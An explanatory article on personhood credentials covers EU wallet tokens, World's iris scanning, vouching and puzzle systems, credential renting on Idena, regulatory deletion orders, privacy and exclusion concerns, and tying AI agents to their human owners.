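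Digital identity wallets in the European Union may soon provide a large base for such credentials. Every member state has to offer one by December 2026, and the personal data set inside must be unique within that state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using these wallets to give people anonymous tokens. Once per period, a person shows the wallet to an issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without being able to see them. The person's browser later spends one token at each site it visits. The site can check the issuer's signature, but even the site and the issuer together can't use the token to identify the visitor.

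EU rules require anyone who queries a wallet to register. On Porcelli's reading, this design would require only the issuer to register, not every website. But it still doesn't enforce a limit per person. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current wallets let people delete a pseudonym and make another. If the issuer allows 50 tokens per pseudonym, someone who creates four pseudonyms can get 200. The Commission's technical plans include a proper limit, but Porcelli found no released wallet that has it.

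Tokens are also weaker than nullifiers against repeat offenders. Each token is a fresh random value, so a site can't recognise somebody it has already banned.

### Twenty million irises

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the best-known biometric system. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company. A device called an Orb, about the size of a football, photographs a person's irises. If the system finds no match among earlier scans, the person gets a World ID.

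Comparing a newcomer with everyone who has enrolled is much harder than unlocking a phone, which involves only one owner. If each comparison has a probability p of wrongly matching two different people, and the system holds N records, the chance of wrongly blocking a newcomer is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For small values this is roughly N × p. With a false-match rate of one in a billion and 20 million records, it comes to

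20,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.02

So about 2% of honest newcomers would be told that they had already enrolled. Because the risk rises as the system grows, it would have averaged about 1% on the way to 20 million, which adds up to around 200,000 people. These rates are examples, not measurements of World's system:

| False matches per comparison | Newcomers blocked at 20 million records | Newcomers blocked at 8 billion records |
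|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Practically all | Practically all |
| One in a billion | 2% | Practically all |
| One in a trillion | 0.002% | 0.8% |

A system for the whole world therefore needs extraordinary accuracy, or a good appeals process.

The issuer can reduce false matches by demanding a closer resemblance, but then it will miss more real duplicates. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) found that when people deliberately changed their faces' appearance, 1.8% of their attempts to enrol again succeeded. If attempts were independent, ten tries would give a person about a 17% chance of a second credential, so an issuer has to limit how often people can try. The figure doesn't apply to World's iris scans, since people can't alter an iris as easily as a facial expression.

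Even with accurate matching, a system can issue one person two credentials if it manages its records badly. Wang and colleagues describe someone starting two enrolments at nearly the same time. Each check correctly finds no earlier record, so both enrolments succeed. They propose rejecting a result if the collection of records has changed since the check. They reproduced the problem on a simplified model of another research system, so it isn't evidence of a fault in World's system.

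Better image generators should make little difference to an iris scanner that examines a real eye with its own sensors. The greater risk lies in the scanner itself. World expects that determined attackers may spoof or compromise its Orb scanners, according to its white paper (quoted in Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024, *Compressed to 0*). Adler and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily check special-purpose hardware for hidden back doors, even when the maker publishes its designs.

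According to Wang and colleagues, World splits the data from each iris into fragments held by separate parties, who compare irises without putting the fragments together. The privacy of this method depends on most of the parties behaving honestly. The fragments must also be stored, because without them the system couldn't recognise a person who came back. World's supporters emphasise that the company has no central database of people, which is therefore true only in a limited sense.

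### Vouching, puzzles and parties

Other systems try to avoid depending on a government or a scanner. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews networks that rely on human judgment, such as voting and vouching.

Proof of Humanity, for example, requires a newcomer to upload a video and an existing member to confirm that the person is genuine, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). During a waiting period, anyone can object that the applicant isn't human or already has an account. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

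Vouching is better at showing that somebody exists than at showing that they have enrolled only once. Adler and colleagues note that a person with several separate social circles might get a credential from each. Video generators add another problem, since a dishonest member could vouch for somebody who doesn't exist with a generated video. Searching the earlier videos for a duplicate wouldn't catch this, because an invented face need not resemble any of them.

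Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, tested all its members at the same moment, every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to pick which of two arrangements of pictures made a sensible story. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that an unusually quick person could keep up two accounts, or very rarely three.

No bots created fake accounts during the study period, which ended in May 2022, but that is little evidence of whether they could today. Porcelli cites a program that now beats humans on most benchmarks of visual reasoning puzzles. A simultaneous test doesn't stop one person from opening a thousand accounts if software can take a thousand tests at once.

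A pseudonym party uses the same timing but replaces the puzzle with physical presence. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses it as a possible foundation for digital voting. People gather at many places at the same time, the organisers close the entrances, and each person collects one anonymous token on the way out. Attendees don't need an iris scan or passport, and generators can't collect tokens because software can't attend in person. The main drawbacks are that people have to attend regularly, those who are ill or at work miss out, and everyone has to trust the organisers of distant events not to hand out extra tokens.

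### Idena's puppeteers

Idena is also the best-documented case of people handing over their credentials. Members earned cryptocurrency for taking part, and the network locked 20% of each member's earnings. This made it risky to buy an account outright, because the seller could withdraw the locked money after the sale, and withdrawing it destroyed the account.

So operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers", rented people instead. At best, they paid participants to keep passing the tests, while they held the secret keys and controlled the accounts themselves. A member earned as little as $2 to $14 for about half an hour of work every few weeks.

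By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and collected almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Nikulin co-founded Idena and Berman owned some of its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Each of those accounts could have belonged to a different human who had passed the test in person. The technical check worked, but a few people still gained control of the network. Neither a more accurate test nor an iris scan would have helped. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about World ID and anonymous tokens, whose guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

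Personhood checks make an attack more expensive. According to Porcelli, by 2010 workers were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, for as little as a dollar per thousand. At that price, 10,000 solutions cost $10. Paying 10,000 people $2 to $14 each for the use of their credentials would cost $20,000 to $140,000. That would deter most spammers but perhaps not a government trying to influence an election.

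A strict limit should also make people less willing to sell, since somebody with only one credential may need it for their own accounts. However, a rented credential becomes more valuable as more services accept it, because the renter gets one account at each. The unlinkable nullifiers that protect honest users also prevent these services from noticing that the same credential was misused elsewhere.

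Coercion is harder to measure. An abusive partner or an employer could demand to use somebody's credential, and the service would still receive a valid proof. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* lists coercion among the flaws of digital identity, but little data has been published on how often it happens with personhood credentials. Regular renewal in person would give a victim a chance to take back control, though many of Idena's members left their accounts with an operator even though they renewed every few weeks.

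### World ID in late 2026

World is by far the largest of these systems, but its growth has slowed:

| Date | People verified |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 million |
| September 2025 | 16.9 million |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million |
| July 2026 | Over 18 million |

The first figure comes from Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* and the third from Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The other two are from Eightco, which invests in World's cryptocurrency. In September 2025, Eightco (2025) announced a goal of 100 million verified people within 12 months. Ten months later, the total had risen by little more than a million.

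Eightco (2026) also reports that more than 39 million people have joined the wider network, so fewer than half of them have visited an Orb. Members have used World ID proofs more than 475 million times since the launch three years earlier. If only the 18 million verified people used them, each did so about 26 times on average, or less than once a month.

World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries in October 2026. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that the app manages three types of proof, of which only "Proof of Human" requires an Orb. A service that accepts World ID therefore has to decide which type it needs, and the weaker ones may not establish that somebody is unique.

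Well-known companies have shown interest, though many of the announcements describe plans or tests:

| Company | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Badge for verified people on calls | Planned in April 2026, adoption announced in October |
| VanEck | Checks on staff | Testing an Orb in its office in April, adoption announced in October |
| Bain Capital | Protection against malicious bots | Adoption announced in October |
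| Tinder | Showing that a real person is behind a profile | Expanding from Japan to the US |
| DocuSign | Showing that a human signed | Testing in April |
| Okta | Linking AI agents to humans | No delivery commitment in April |

Axios reported the April plans, except for the caveat about Okta, which comes from SecurityBrief. Jeff John Roberts covers the October announcements in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, an item in Fortune's newsletter (Nusca, 2026).

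### The badge on a Zoom call

Zoom's badge checks more than an ordinary personhood credential does. The caller looks into a phone camera, and an app compares their face with the encrypted record from the Orb. This makes it harder to use somebody else's World ID, since the person who enrolled has to be there.

Roberts's claim that the badge also shows that callers are who they claim to be holds only if the company has linked each badge to an employee's account. Otherwise, an impostor could pose as the chief financial officer using a valid World ID of his own. The company could make that link when staff enrol at an Orb in the office.

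The check also takes place on the phone, while the video on the call may come from a laptop. Unless the software compares the images from both devices, the badge shows only that the right person was at the phone, not that the video is unaltered. Like any selfie check, this one depends on the phone to deliver a genuine picture.

Even a basic version might have helped the employee at Arup. If the firm had required badges for calls about money, he would have seen that none of the senior colleagues in the meeting had one.

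### Orders to delete

In November 2025, Thailand's data protection authorities ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend all operations in the country, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. That equals about 7% of the number of people World had verified by then. DL News also mentions regulatory scrutiny in Germany in December 2024. In 2024, Adler and colleagues noted that some governments had restricted World's data collection and that some of those restrictions had ended.

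World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that people don't have to give the company their photo and that "everything is open source and auditable". This addresses the worry that employees might browse through pictures of eyes, but not whether people gave proper consent or whether a private company should be comparing irises at all.

Deletion also conflicts with the system's purpose, because once World erases the last trace of somebody's iris, it can't tell if that person enrols again. Cancelling the old credential at the same time would keep them to one working World ID. But the new ID would have a new secret, so any forum that had banned the old nullifier would treat them as a newcomer.

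### What users want

Published studies of what ordinary people think of these credentials are still small. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people after reviewing existing systems. Many were sceptical, partly because the technology was new and they couldn't tell what might go wrong. They saw the appeal in games and paid surveys, where fake accounts take opportunities from real people.

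Participants' willingness to enrol depended on what they had to hand over, who issued the credential and what they would use it for. They often considered face recognition more robust than fingerprints. When asked to design their own system, they suggested credentials that expire, repeated biometric checks and government supervision of the issuer.

Some of these wishes conflict with the aims of Adler and colleagues. For instance, repeated biometric checks would make it harder to rent out a credential, but they would require collecting sensitive data more often. The 23 interviews were about a mostly hypothetical product and can't predict how many people would enrol, but they do suggest that a proof of privacy won't persuade people who don't trust the issuer.

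### Exclusion, surveillance and power

Any requirement to prove personhood will shut some people out. Around 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. People without papers can still have their irises scanned, but only if they can get to an Orb.

Adler and colleagues recommend that services accept several issuers, so that people without a passport can use another route. However, this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts three issuers and each gives a person one credential, one person can open three accounts. That seems a reasonable compromise, because three accounts are far less useful to a manipulator than 3,000. Accepting several issuers also helps people who have a passport but distrust their government.

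One proposal is to make credentials optional for basic services. This works only if people without one can still take part on fair terms. If platforms rank verified accounts higher, or readers start to assume that unverified accounts are bots, people won't feel very free to go without a credential. Photographers who leave out provenance records for their own safety face much the same problem.

A properly designed credential uses cryptography to let a service count people without learning their names. This addresses one fear about surveillance well, and it is much more private than asking everyone to upload a driving licence. Adler and colleagues worry that websites overwhelmed by AI accounts will demand such uploads if nothing better is available.

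But the credential protects only its own use, so websites can still recognise visitors by their browsers and network addresses. Porcelli warns that timing can also reveal something if somebody collects new tokens and visits a site moments later. A dishonest service could falsely tell holders that they must upload an identity card to renew a credential. People who believe that the state can trace their posts may keep quiet even if it can't.

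A government that issues the underlying identity can also refuse or withdraw it. In Porcelli's design, the state can't see what anyone reads, but it can cancel a person's identity data and so prevent them from getting more tokens. If most of the web required tokens, that person would effectively be shut out of most of it. Even if few sites required them, a hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents and then dismiss their anonymous posts as the work of bots.

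Private issuers raise similar questions, and voters can't hold them to account. An issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist, and no service could tell from the proof. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open software and competition between issuers. Competition may be hard to maintain, since services will prefer the credential that most of their users already have.

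Some of the lead authors worked at OpenAI, which shares a co-founder with World and makes the sort of AI that creates demand for such credentials. The paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID, and it prefers having many issuers, which wouldn't suit a company that hoped to be the only issuer.

### Credentials for AI agents

People increasingly ask AI agents to shop, book and write for them, which makes simply separating humans from bots less useful. World's AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their credential to an agent, so a shop can confirm that a human authorised the purchase.

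*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends one root credential for each human, with every agent tied to the human it works for. Others could then see when several agents belong to the same person, without necessarily learning who that is. Giving each agent its own personhood credential would make no sense. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to count and that copying one costs almost nothing.

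Suppose somebody sends 50 agents to an online auction to bid up the price of his own bicycle. If each agent has to show a nullifier from its owner's credential, all 50 show the same value, and the auction site can see that the bids come from one person. If one agent commits fraud, the site can ban the owner, which also blocks the other 49. Adler and colleagues see this as a way to keep people anonymous while holding them responsible for their agents. However, a victim who wants to sue needs the owner's name, which a nullifier doesn't provide.

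Delegation also changes what other people can conclude from the proof. Porcelli's design deliberately prevents a site from distinguishing a page that a person reads from one that their program fetches. A news site that wants to keep out anonymous scrapers may accept this, but a dating site user probably wouldn't if messages from a "verified human" came from that person's software. The dating site can forbid delegation, but once an account is open, it has to look for signs of automation such as round-the-clock activity, and a capable agent could easily be told to stop replying at night.
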